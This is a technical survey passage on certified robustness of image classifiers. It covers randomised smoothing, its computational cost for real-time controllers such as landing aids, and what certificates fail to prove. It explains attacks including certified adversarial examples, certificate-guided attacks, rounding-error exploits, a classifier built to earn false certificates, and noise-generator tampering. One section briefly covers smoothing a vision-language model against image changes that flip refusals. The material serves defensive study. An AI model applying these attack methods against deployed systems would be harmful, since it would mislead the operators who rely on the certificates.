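With a fixed noise level, a designer has to trade clean accuracy against large certified radii. In the table, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 makes certificates at radius 2 possible but lowers clean accuracy by 18 points. Some images can still be classified correctly under more noise than others, so a designer might prefer to choose σ separately for each image.

An attacker's change to the image could then also change σ, but the smoothing theorem assumes that σ stays the same. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid guarantees, and that the standard approach allows σ to vary only slowly from one input to another, with tighter limits in higher dimensions.

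Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by requiring σ to be constant only within the certified radius. Their method smooths the choice of σ as well as the classification:

1. A small network sees many noisy copies of the image and votes for one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. These copies all have the same fixed amount of noise, at least as strong as the highest option.
2. The usual certification procedure gives a radius R₁ within which the winning noise level cannot change.
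3. The classifier votes on new copies with the chosen noise level, which gives a radius R₂ for the label.
4. The final radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

Every input within that radius uses the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies there. Each of the two certificates fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α.

To train the small network, Sun and colleagues measure the radius that each noise level gives for each training image. They then set target probabilities proportional to e^R, where R is the radius, so that choosing the wrong noise level counts more when it loses more radius. If the three levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the targets are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice hardly matters, and the targets are nearly equal at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32.

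On CIFAR-10, the paper reports relative improvements of 15.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 20.0 per cent at radius 0.75 over an earlier method with a variable noise level, or about 6 percentage points each. A well-chosen fixed level often does better. On ImageNet, a fixed σ = 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than the variable level at every radius in the table up to 1.5, and σ = 1 does at radius 2. The advantage of the variable level is that one classifier keeps 74 per cent clean accuracy and still certifies 17 per cent of images at radius 2. A designer who needs protection up to one known radius would do better with a fixed level.

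### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

The best-known theoretical explanation of the trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and others in 2019, whom Kaulen and colleagues cite for it. The most accurate classifier may rely on many weak clues, and an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change. A simple model shows how. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and give each input two kinds of features:

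- one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise;
- 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, and an ℓ∞ attacker would have to change that feature by at least 1 to affect the answer. Averaging the weak features raises clean accuracy to 99.87 per cent, because the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(3). But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can change the mean to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to 0.13 per cent.

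Combining the two kinds of features does not solve the problem. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as misleading ones, so each gain in accuracy on unaltered inputs with a misleading strong feature can reduce accuracy under attack by 19 times as much. Accuracy under this attack is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate, which means that a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent.

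More training data cannot remove this conflict, because it follows from how the features relate to the label. It is less clear whether real photographs impose a similar limit. People hardly notice changes of 8/255, which suggests that photographs contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at that radius.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Several changes to training have raised clean and certified accuracy together, so the classifiers in the tables were not already at a limit set by the data.

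Hu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of training data. Adding generated images to the training set of a 256-million-weight LipNeXt network raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 percentage points and its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by nearly 12. Without those images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

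With more data, larger networks improve both clean and certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Tuning can also raise both. On Tiny-ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, Mao and colleagues measured 35.97 per cent clean and 27.73 per cent certified accuracy for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that raised these to 39.75 and 30.67 per cent.

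Part of the loss has proved harder to remove. When Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-weight network on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 57.0 per cent with training for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0 per cent with training for a radius of 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every certified training method that Kaulen and colleagues tuned still certified only about 35 per cent of images.

Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at radius 0.3 and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none of the six networks could certify. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. All six methods use interval bounds, so the cause could be the images themselves or a weakness the methods share.

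## How much computation does a guarantee cost?

A guarantee requires extra computation and reduces accuracy. Training happens once, on whatever hardware the developer can afford. Certifying a test set happens before deployment and can take days. Once the system is in use, inference runs on every input, often under a deadline. For example, a controller that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds to process each camera frame.

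### Training

A forward pass runs an input through the network, and a backward pass computes the gradients. An ordinary training step uses one of each, and each PGD step adds another pair, so adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a one-day training run would take about eight days. The trained network needs no extra computation in use.

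FGSM takes a single attack step, so training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training and a quarter as much as training with seven PGD steps. However, using only one step risks catastrophic overfitting. A developer can watch for this by running PGD on some held-out images after each epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so FGSM training needs 100,000 forward-backward passes per epoch, and a 20-step PGD test on 500 images adds 10,000, or a tenth more. The test can detect catastrophic overfitting but does not prevent it.

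Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, so pure IBP training needs less computation than seven-step adversarial training. SABR and MTL-IBP also run an attack. If the attack has k steps, they need roughly k + 2 and k + 3 times as much computation as ordinary training, respectively. Tuning multiplies these figures because it requires training many networks. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, trained 300 to map the trade-off for one method.

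Training a smoothed classifier on one noisy copy of each image takes as much computation as ordinary training. SmoothAdv attacks m noisy copies together over k steps, which multiplies the computation by about m(k + 1), or 44 with four copies and ten steps. Training a Lipschitz network takes only the ordinary passes, plus the computation needed to keep its matrices orthogonal.

### Certifying a test set

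In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes from a ResNet-50, a standard image network. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. At 110 seconds each, their 500 ImageNet images took about 15 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours. This is practical before deployment because the work divides easily among many cards.

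The running time of complete verification is less predictable. Mao et al. and Kaulen et al. allowed their verifiers up to 1,000 seconds per image. One machine would need 116 days if all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images ran to that limit. Certified training makes the actual time far shorter, because bounds that are quick to compute settle many of the images. MTL-IBP at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 left about 3 per cent of the test set undecided, or about 300 images, which would take three and a half days at 1,000 seconds each.

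A certified test set supports a claim about a population of inputs. If 49 per cent of test images have a certificate at radius 0.5, then about the same share of similar images will keep their correct label under any attack of that size, provided the system classifies by the vote. Test results can't identify which new frames belong to that 49 per cent, so a landing aid that should break off the approach when a frame is unsafe needs a certificate for each frame.

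### Certifying every frame

The table counts forward passes per image. It omits a complete verifier because the amount of computation varies so much. The verifier's 1,000-second limit spans 20,000 control periods.

| Method | To classify | To classify and certify |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | No certificate |
| IBP training, checked with intervals | 1 | About 3 |
| Lipschitz constant 1 | 1 | 1 |
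| Randomised smoothing | 100 or more | About 100,000 |

Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds using 100 votes, with 65 per cent accuracy. That is three 50-millisecond control periods for a label without a certificate. Computing the certificate takes 110 seconds, or 2,200 periods. Splitting the votes among several graphics cards would shorten the delay, but finishing within one period would take about 2,200 cards.

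At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, one card can process about 45 votes before the deadline. Suppose five are used to choose the candidate class and the other 40 to estimate its share of the vote. If all 40 are for that class, the certified radius is 1σ at α = 0.001. If 36 are, the radius is only 0.46σ, although a true share of 90 per cent would justify 1.28σ. One card can therefore certify an input within the deadline, but only at small radii.

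Continuous use also raises the number of false certificates. At 20 frames a second, a system processes 72,000 frames an hour, so with α = 0.001, up to 72 certificates an hour could be false on average. Lowering α to one in a million reduces this limit to about one every 14 hours.

A Lipschitz network avoids both problems but has lower certified accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists certified accuracies on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The largest LipNeXt network reaches 41.2 per cent with one pass, and a smoothed ResNet-50 reaches 56.1 per cent with 2,000 passes. The work in one pass also depends on the network's size. This LipNeXt network has two billion weights and ResNet-50 has about 26 million, so a designer would have to time the network on the vehicle's hardware before relying on it to finish in 50 milliseconds.

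### Stopping the vote early

Sequential sampling saves votes by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Besides the rule that tests after 2, 4, 8 and so on votes, Voráček gives one based on betting. Suppose σ = 1 and the required radius is 0.5, so that the winner's share must exceed Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The procedure works as follows:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if the share were exactly 0.69.
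2. The gambler divides each stake according to the votes so far, and so grows rich if the true share is clearly different from 0.69.
3. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in 1,000. Once the gambler has 1,000 units, the certifier can therefore reject a share of 0.69 with α = 0.001.
4. If the votes point to a higher share, the certifier issues the certificate. If they point to a lower one, it gives up on this image.

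The limit in step 3 applies to the whole game, so the certifier can check after every vote. If all votes agree, it stops after 25 votes, while a test with the number of votes fixed in advance would need 19.

On CIFAR-10, this rule took an average of 531 votes and 0.05 seconds to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5. At radii of 1.25 and 2, it took about 2,150 votes and 0.17 seconds. The 0.05-second figure equals the controller's deadline, but it is an average for 32×32 images, and an image whose share is close to the threshold can take far longer. A controller would have to stop at the deadline and treat any undecided frame as uncertified.

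The guarantee for each input holds in full, but only for the radius chosen beforehand. Finding the largest certifiable radius still takes a lot of computation. Voráček's methods needed about 200,000 votes, twice the usual number, to narrow the winning class's share of the vote to an interval 0.01 wide.

### Accepting a smaller radius

Another way to save is to draw fewer votes and accept the smaller radius that they support. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. They estimate that n votes give, on average, a fraction

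1 − 1.64 · z/√n

of the radius that unlimited votes would give, where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The estimate assumes that for nearly all images the winner's share is at least 0.7. It gives 98 per cent for 100,000 votes, 83 per cent for 1,000 and 46 per cent for 100. By this formula, a hundredfold saving reduces the average radius by about a sixth, and a thousandfold saving by more than half.

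They found the same in an experiment that smoothed LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful, so the certificate means that no small change to the image can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. With 100 votes, the average radius was about half as large as with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15 per cent lower. The same approach would suit a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands, because each command can serve as a class.

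The loss is also larger than average for the most robust images. A thousand unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 2.46σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.23, so the 29 per cent of ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 1.5 would all lose that certificate. Any smaller radius that is still certified remains a valid guarantee for the individual input.

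Seferis and colleagues also measured how long noisy copies take to run in parallel. On four A100 cards, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single copy. A hundred took 2.8 seconds and a thousand about 38. Parallel hardware can run a small vote in almost the same time as a single copy, but only when no other task needs the same capacity. A model this large misses a 50-millisecond deadline even when it runs only once.

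### A cheaper base classifier

The total computation also depends on how much each vote requires. Lei and colleagues report that rRCM, their combined denoiser and classifier, reduces the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85 on average. They timed it on ImageNet with one A800 card, alongside three methods that use diffusion models. DiffSmooth and DensePure add further votes or denoising steps to the basic diffusion denoiser.

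| Classifier | Votes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s |
| DiffSmooth, fastest setting | 10,000 | 4 min 41 s |
| DensePure, fastest setting | 10,000 | 17 min 8 s |
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s |
| rRCM | 100,000 | 53 s |
| rRCM, largest version | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s |

With 10,000 votes each, rRCM is about 39, 47 and 171 times faster than the three diffusion methods, an average of about 85. Compared with a plain network trained on noise, it is only 1.5 times faster for the same number of votes, and Lei and colleagues attribute this to newer software. On CIFAR-10 it is slower, taking 16 seconds against 4. The factor of 85 therefore measures how much computation diffusion denoisers need, and is little guide to how much smoothing needs in general.

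The rRCM results support drawing fewer votes. Reducing the number from 100,000 to 10,000 lowered certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at every radius up to 2.5. The guarantee for each input is unchanged, because rRCM only replaces the base classifier and the same theorem applies. The computation still takes six seconds, or 120 control periods.

### One pass and an average guarantee

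Reaching a single pass has so far meant weakening the guarantee. RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the image without noise:

1. Before deployment, the developer runs up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image through the base classifier and stores the vote shares.
2. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier and learns to predict these shares.
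3. On separate calibration images, the developer compares the surrogate's top share, q, with a lower bound on that class's true share, and chooses a correction δ large enough for most of the images.
4. In use, the surrogate runs once, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, if σ = 0.25, q = 0.90 and δ = 0.06, the radius is 0.25 instead of 0.32. On four image datasets, the share of images given a correct label and a positive radius was at most 0.84 percentage points lower with RRISE than with 10,000 votes. Including preparation, RRISE used less total computation than the full vote after 50,000 to 100,000 images, which a 20 Hz controller processes in 42 to 83 minutes. Compared with methods that already stop early, it needed about 200,000 images on CIFAR-10 before it saved computation.

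The original guarantee holds for any input, apart from a small chance that an unlucky sample makes it wrong. RRISE's guarantee holds with a stated probability for an image drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. In the main comparison, Park and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 25 per cent for both RRISE and the ordinary vote. A lower rate requires a larger δ, which gives smaller radii.

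A more serious problem for security is that the calibration does not cover attacked images, because they do not come from that source. An attacker can search for a change that makes the surrogate predict a high vote share for the wrong class. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, but the system returns the surrogate's label. RRISE can estimate radii for unaltered images with little computation, but it cannot replace the vote on an image that someone may have altered.

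ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, does cover attacked images, as long as the unaltered originals resemble the calibration images. The developer runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. In use, the system adds noise to the received image once, runs the network, and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold. Only images without a full certificate can lead to a false approval, so the developer sets the threshold high enough that few of these pass. To allow for attacks of length r, the permitted rate of such passes on the calibration images drops from α to

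Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

the same shift as in the smoothing proof. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7 per cent at r = 0.14, 0.41 per cent at r = 0.5 and 0.08 per cent at r = 0.75. Showing a rate as low as 0.08 per cent takes at least 1,200 calibration images, which probably explains why the ImageNet results for the standard version stop at 0.5.

The certificate takes one pass, but choosing the label by vote still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. At the 2019 speed of 1.1 milliseconds per pass, that is 56 milliseconds. Certified accuracy drops from 56.1 to 48.5 per cent at radius 0.14, and from 47.6 to 28.0 per cent at 0.5. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC does not certify an input recovers the lost certificates, but takes 829 passes on average at radius 0.14.

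ProxC's guarantee also holds only on average, with wrong approvals making up at most 5 per cent of all inputs. At radius 0.5 it approves only 29 per cent of images, so up to about one approval in six could be wrong, although the measured error rate was 0.26 per cent of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets. It is poorly suited to landings, because the frames of one approach resemble each other. If the threshold fails for a particular runway in a particular light, it may fail for frame after frame, while the average error rate over all landings stays below 5 per cent.

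## What does a certificate leave unproved?

A robustness certificate does not prove that a classifier's output is correct, or that nobody altered the input beforehand. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness therefore does not yet make a system secure. Their argument has five steps:

1. A certificate gives a distance within which no input receives a different label. Researchers often call this a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but that is only right if the current label is correct.
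2. The calculation never uses the correct label. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75 per cent of the vote earns a certificate for every image, with a radius of 0.67σ.
3. An attacker can therefore alter an image so that it receives both a wrong label and a certificate for that label.
4. It follows that a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the image.
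5. Anyone who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, which makes it easier to find where they are.

They conclude that certificates can give users a false sense of security and may even help attackers.

### Certified adversarial examples

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that attackers can obtain certificates for wrong labels. The attack searches for a change to an image that makes the classifier choose the same wrong class on hundreds of noisy copies, so that the vote for that class is nearly unanimous. It allows the change to be large in the ℓ2 norm but penalises rough textures and shifts in colour. The resulting change mostly lightens or darkens smooth areas of the image, which people hardly notice.

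On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. A system that used certified radius to measure reliability would therefore have rated the attacked images higher on average. On ImageNet the attacked images had a smaller average radius, 0.38 against 0.61, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes to save computation. The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the larger networks certified wrong labels for about 33 per cent of attacked images and correct labels for only about 29 per cent of unaltered ones.

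These certificates are all correct. One attacked ImageNet image had a certified radius of 0.24, and the original had a radius of 0.13. Because the two images received different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least 0.37, the sum of the two radii, which is well outside the certified ball around the original.

### What holds against a bounded attacker

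Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius. For the final label to be correct as well, three conditions must hold:

- the attacker changes the image by at most some length r;
- the classifier labels the original image correctly;
- the certified radius at the original image is greater than r.

A deployed system has only the image it receives, so it cannot check the certified radius around the original. It can compute a certificate for the received image instead. If that certificate's radius is greater than r, the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same label, so the attacker has not changed the label.

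The system cannot check whether it labelled the original image correctly, but the developer can estimate how often it does from clean accuracy, provided that the images in use resemble the test images. The value of r cannot be calculated from the image either, because it depends on what an attacker or the weather can physically do. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate gives no information about an attack without a bound on the attacker, but once there is a bound, the certificate rules out every attack that would have changed the label.

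An attacker who stays within the bound may still be able to remove the certificate. Under randomised smoothing, a change of length r can reduce the certified radius by as much as r. The original input therefore needs a radius above 2r for every altered version to keep a certificate of radius r, which means a radius above 1 when r = 0.5. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5 reached a radius of 1, with a correct label, on 37 per cent of test images. On the other 63 per cent, either the label is wrong or an attacker may be able to remove the certificate.

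### How certificates help an attacker

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that uses the certificates in two stages:

1. Starting from the original image, take a step slightly longer than the certified radius, in the direction that brings the top two classes closer together. Shorter steps would be wasted, because the label cannot change within the radius. Repeat until the label changes.
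2. From the adversarial example, move back towards the original by slightly less than the certified radius at the new point. The wrong label is guaranteed to survive this step. Repeat to make the change as small as possible.

Suppose the decision boundary is 4 units from the original input and the attack overshoots to 6 units. If the classifier is linear, the certified radius at that point is 2, so the attacker can move back to just over 4 units from the original in one step.

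On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but this comparison is biased towards the new attack because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. The new attack succeeded on 63 per cent of images and PGD on 82 per cent, so PGD's median may include harder images.

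Every adversarial example the attack finds lies outside the certified ball around the original, so the attack does not break any certificate. *Et Tu Certifications* recommends releasing only the label, since anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can work out the radius. This makes an attack harder for someone without access to the network, but does little against a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure privately.

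In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. They support this claim about behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that came to be used as advertising. Their argument is a good reason to state the threat model next to every certificate, but it does little to justify doing without certificates.

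### False certificates in continuous use

A controller in continuous use can accumulate many false smoothing certificates, as the earlier estimate of up to 72 an hour showed, but lowering α costs surprisingly little. If all n votes agree, the number needed to certify a radius R is

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(R/σ)),

so it grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For a controller that makes 20 decisions a second:

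| α | False certificates allowed, on average | Unanimous votes for a radius of 2σ | Unanimous votes for a radius of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 72 an hour | about 300 | about 5,100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | one in 14 hours | about 600 | about 10,200 |
| 10⁻⁹ | one in 19 months | about 900 | about 15,300 |

Making α a million times smaller triples the number of votes needed. If the votes are divided, keeping the same margin of error takes nearly four times as many. A designer could instead keep 100,000 votes and accept a maximum radius of 3.5σ rather than 3.8σ.

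α limits the probability that each certificate is false, so the hourly rate of false certificates also depends on how many the system issues. At 20 certificates per second, limiting false certificates to one per billion hours would require α to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes 4.6 times as many unanimous votes as α = 10⁻³.

These figures are upper limits, and a false certificate does harm only if an attacker also finds a change to the input that is smaller than the claimed radius but large enough to change the label chosen by the vote.

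The limit on the average number of false certificates holds even if the failures are correlated, but correlated failures can cluster in consecutive frames. With fresh noise for every frame, the probability of false certificates on three particular frames in a row is at most one in a billion when α = 10⁻³. If the system reuses the same noise and the frames are nearly identical, one unrepresentative sample can cause false certificates on all three.

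### Rounding errors, bugs and weak random numbers

At very low values of α, the calculation itself may be a more likely source of false certificates than an unlucky sample. The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits the difference. For a single colour value x, it answers class 1 if

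(x − a) + a = x

and class 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic this equation always holds. On a computer, it holds for practically every number produced by adding noise to a, but often fails for numbers produced by adding noise to something else.

With σ = 0.5, the classifier assigned class 1 to all 100,000 noisy copies of the input a. The usual Clopper–Pearson bound then certifies a radius of 1.9, and a more cautious bound gives 1.26. Both certificates are wrong, because at x = 0, which is 0.82 from a, class 1 received 46 per cent of the vote and the smoothed classifier returned class 0. The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs having many values in common. Rounding makes the two sets of possible values slightly different, and the classifier can use the difference to distinguish the inputs.

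The same method works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that correctly labels 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and receives a certificate of radius 3 on each, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set could hide such a classifier inside a normal network. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in the ordinary trained networks they tested, where their correction changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

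The correction rounds each noisy colour value to a whole brightness step and draws the rounded value directly, using random whole numbers. In the example above, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is valid. When the program reused one set of noise for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise, it took 31.7 seconds. On ImageNet with 10,000 votes, the time rose from 8.65 to 129 seconds, although Voráček and Hein think better programming could fix this.

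Reusing noise is acceptable for a fixed test set but risky in a controller, because an attacker who learned the stored noise could tailor an input perturbation to it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Rounding errors can also invalidate deterministic certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside certified balls even for linear classifiers, for which the certified radius has an exact formula. Some of the rounding errors they exploited were as small as 10⁻¹³. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value.

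Ordinary programming errors can also make a certifier issue false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes such an error in a published certifier based on Lipschitz constants. If all the class scores were equal, the program certified the output at any radius, although the correct radius is zero. An attacker with the network's weights can use gradient descent to find an input whose scores are all zero, and Tobler et al. did this for three image datasets. Their own certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

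Smoothing also depends on the source of its random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on the generator that secretly replace the Gaussian noise with a different distribution. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect either attack at their default settings. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 but the program uses σ = 0.5 in the formula, every reported radius is twice as large as the vote justifies.

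### Votes counted after a filter

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that a certificate can be false if a designer discards the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and puts the vote share among the rest into the usual formula.

Their example has a single input value and σ = 1. The network is more than 90 per cent confident in class 0 below −1 and in class 1 above 1, and the filter discards everything in between. For an input of −0.1:

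1. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184, and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136.
2. The filter therefore keeps 32 per cent of the copies, and class 0 wins 0.184/0.320 = 57.6 per cent of the votes among them.
3. The usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19.
4. By symmetry, the two classes tie at an input of 0, so the decision boundary is only 0.1 away. At 0.01 the label is already class 1, although this point lies well inside the claimed radius.

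The smoothing theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the input moves. The probability of class 0 among the kept copies is a ratio of two such probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the votes come from the two tails of the noise, where a small shift in the input causes a large relative change in probability.

The correction keeps the filter and the predictions but counts each class as a share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. The radius becomes

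R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The shortcut of setting the rival's share to one minus the winner's would not work here, because the winner has far less than half of all the copies. The certifier needs a separate upper bound on the rival. With 10,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.001, sampling error reduces the radius in this example to about 0.05.

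Khilji and colleagues also prove that, for a general filter, no share of the retained votes below 100 per cent guarantees any positive radius. The usual formula remains valid for filters that keep a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a published system with a confidence filter, they found verified label changes inside radii calculated from the retained votes.

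### Average certified radius

Many papers compare smoothed classifiers by *average certified radius*, the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can score higher on this metric than an accurate one. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of two classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other labels every image correctly with 90 per cent of the vote. The first can have the larger average radius, although it misclassifies half the images.

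| Votes per image | Always the same answer | Always correct, with 90% of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The classifier that is wrong on half the images scores best in three of the four rows. A unanimous vote gives a very large radius, and in the average these large radii offset the images with no certificate. Raising an image's correct vote share from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 76 per cent.

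Sun and colleagues found that seven papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 claimed the best results based only on average certified radius, even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius. On CIFAR-10, several well-known training methods raised the average but did worse on the hardest images than simple training on noise. The team then achieved a record average with a method that discards hard images during training.

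Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that certifying an image means comparing its radius with one chosen in advance. If an attacker can make changes of up to 0.5, a radius of 3 on a clear view of the runway does not make up for a missing certificate on a hazy one. The designer therefore needs to know the certified accuracy at the required radius. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of vote shares.

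### What a controller does when the classifier abstains

In a benchmark, an abstention counts as an error. A controller still has to act when the model abstains, even if it only keeps the previous command. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft travels 3.5 metres in one 50-millisecond frame but 210 metres in three seconds, so a command that is harmless to keep for one missing frame may be dangerous to keep for sixty.

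Abstention can be common even without an attacker. With 1,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained on 4 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images. At 20 frames a second, this rate would mean 48 abstentions a minute, probably in runs because consecutive frames look alike. If the controller also requires a certificate of a useful radius, far more frames will fail.

An attacker can force abstentions, so the designer has to treat a long run of them as a possible attack. The fallback must be safe from every state in which the classifier might abstain, and for as long as the abstentions last. It should not depend on the same camera and network. A landing system could, for example, break off the approach and climb away, but only while the aircraft has enough height, speed and fuel. The designer would have to set a point on the approach by which the system must have enough certified frames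 to continue, and provide another source of guidance after that point. Even then, an attacker could keep the aircraft from landing by forcing it to break off every approach, without causing a wrong label.

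## Which physical disturbances can a certified set describe?

A certified radius has the units of the network's inputs, so its physical meaning depends on what those inputs measure. If the input is a distance in metres, a radius of 5 covers a measurement error of up to 5 metres. If the inputs are the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 camera image, a radius of 1 does not correspond to any particular physical event. Many real disturbances have to be described with a different kind of set.

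### Speed, distance and angle

Suppose a controller receives an aircraft's distance from the runway in metres, its speed in metres per second and its heading in degrees. A plain ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an error of 1 metre, 1 metre per second or 1 degree. An error of 1 metre may hardly matter, while an error of 1 degree does. If the distance were in kilometres, the same radius would allow an error of 1,000 metres.

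The sensors' specifications provide a better scale. If the sensors are accurate to 10 metres, 1 metre per second and 0.5 degrees, the possible errors form a box with those half-widths. Interval bound propagation can use this box directly because its formulas do not require equal half-widths. If the network is small, a complete verifier may give an exact answer.

Randomised smoothing needs *anisotropic* noise, which has a separate level σᵢ for each input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) extends the smoothing theorem to this case. Dividing each input by its own σᵢ gives the noise a level of 1 in every direction, so the usual theorem applies to the rescaled change. The label stays the same as long as

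√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions with more noise. Suppose the designer sets each σᵢ to twice the sensor's maximum error, which gives 20 metres, 2 metres per second and 1 degree. At a corner of the error box, every term under the root is ¼, so the left side is √3/2, or about 0.87. The certificate covers the whole box if the winning class has more than 81 per cent of the vote. With 30 inputs scaled the same way, the threshold would be 99.7 per cent.

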